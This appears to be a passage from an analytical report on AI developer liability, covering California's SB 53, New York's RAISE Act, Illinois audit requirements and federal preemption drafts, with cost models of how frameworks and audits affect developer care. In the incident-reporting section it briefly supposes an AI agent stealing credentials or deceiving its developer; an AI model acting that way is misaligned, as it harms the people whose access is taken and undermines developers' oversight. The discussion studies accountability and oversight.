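Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to.

Some state proposals would ease the developer's task instead of the victim's. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposals for safe harbours based on a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such a safe harbour gives developers certainty, but it encourages them to spend on the precautions that the framework makes visible.

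### Whether a published framework sets a standard of care

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how they were used. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, a weaker law that focuses on transparency instead.

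SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether safeguards are adequate, protect model weights and respond to incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

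A victim cannot sue under SB 53, but the framework might still help in a negligence case. California law presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury, and the violation caused the injury. A developer that broke its published promises and contributed to a catastrophe could face that presumption. The Raines and the security company probably could not use it, because SB 53 is about much larger disasters. They could still offer the broken promise as ordinary evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

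The framework would be most useful to a court that does not know what to require. The court could start from what the developer said it would do, instead of working out from first principles how many people should review alerts. It would still have to find out whether the developer did what it said.

Developers also write their own frameworks, and the running example shows why they might keep them vague. Suppose that with a vague framework, a court detects a missing hidden precaution 15% of the time and never blames a careful developer. The developer skips the precaution and expects to pay $5.8 million in care and damages. In a specific framework, the developer commits to having a named person review every alert and keep a log. Suppose this raises the detection rate to 60%, but also leads the court to blame a careful developer 10% of the time, because a careful team sometimes misses a log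 entry.

| Framework | Expected cost with visible precaution only | Expected cost with both | Developer's choice | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | $5.8m | $7m | Visible only | $16m |
| Specific | $11.2m | $7.6m | Both | $13m |

Society gains $3 million from the specific framework, but the developer loses $1.8 million by publishing it. A developer might publish it anyway to win customers or keep its staff. Otherwise, a legislature that wants usable standards has to prescribe some of the detail itself or let a regulator prescribe it.

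Voluntary promises could matter in the same way. In September 2026 AI executives signed a White House commitment that sets out layers of controls and audits for companies to implement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments. Negligence law may give the document more force than either suggested, because courts treat an industry's own standards as evidence of reasonable care. But the commitment would help a plaintiff only as far as they can show that a signatory fell short of it.

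### What incident reports add

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These reports could reveal some of the harms that victims don't report, since victims often do not know that a model harmed them.

California's definition is narrow. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that stole credentials but hurt nobody might fall outside the definition unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The state also does not release the reports as public records and publishes only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027. A victim would have to learn of the incident some other way and then request the developer's copy of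 the report in discovery.

The record-keeping rule may help plaintiffs more. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must keep the full version for five years. A plaintiff can ask for a document that the developer would otherwise be free to discard.

### Whether an audit shows effort

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest in checking what developers actually do. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits are due in 2028, so nobody can yet say how thorough they will be.

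Unlike a court, an auditor can question staff while they still remember their work, return every year, and investigate without waiting for an accident. But an audit against a framework might only confirm that a policy exists and that someone signed the forms, without examining how hard anyone worked.

Suppose an audit is the only evidence about the hidden precaution, and a court holds a developer liable after an accident if the developer failed the audit. A careful developer fails 5% of the time because of clerical errors. By the earlier formula, the precaution is then worth taking only if a careless developer fails more than 27.5% of the time, so an auditor who caught three careless developers in ten would be enough. If both kinds of developer failed 5% of the time, the precaution would save only $0.3 million, and the audit would be a waste of money.

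A superficial audit can even lead a developer to take less care. Suppose that without an audit, a court would detect a missing precaution 30% of the time and never blame a careful developer, which makes the precaution barely worth taking for the developer. If a clean audit report persuades half of the juries that would have found carelessness that the developer was careful, the detection rate falls to 15% and the developer drops the precaution. The social cost rises from $13 million to $16 million, plus the auditor's fee.

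How much a court can learn from an audit therefore depends on what the auditor must examine and who chooses the auditor. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor has reason to prefer one that asks for documents over one that interviews engineers. The access that Anthropic gave METR is closer to what an audit of effort requires. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, asked the Senate to require something similar, with employee-level access for independent researchers throughout a model's development. Under strict liability, the same audit could be private advice to the developer, which would want to hear about lapses before they caused an accident.

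### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress may replace the state laws before anyone learns how well they work. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would apply similar requirements nationwide. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents, and submit to third-party audits, or face penalties and injunctions. In return, states could not enforce their own laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

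Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care, which is a negligence concept, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the override extended to liability laws such as A5607, it could stop states from making developers pay regardless of care, and victims' compensation would again depend on what they could prove about the developer's care. The power to block models would partly make up for this if officials could judge a developer's safety work better than a court can, because they could refuse a release before an accident happened.
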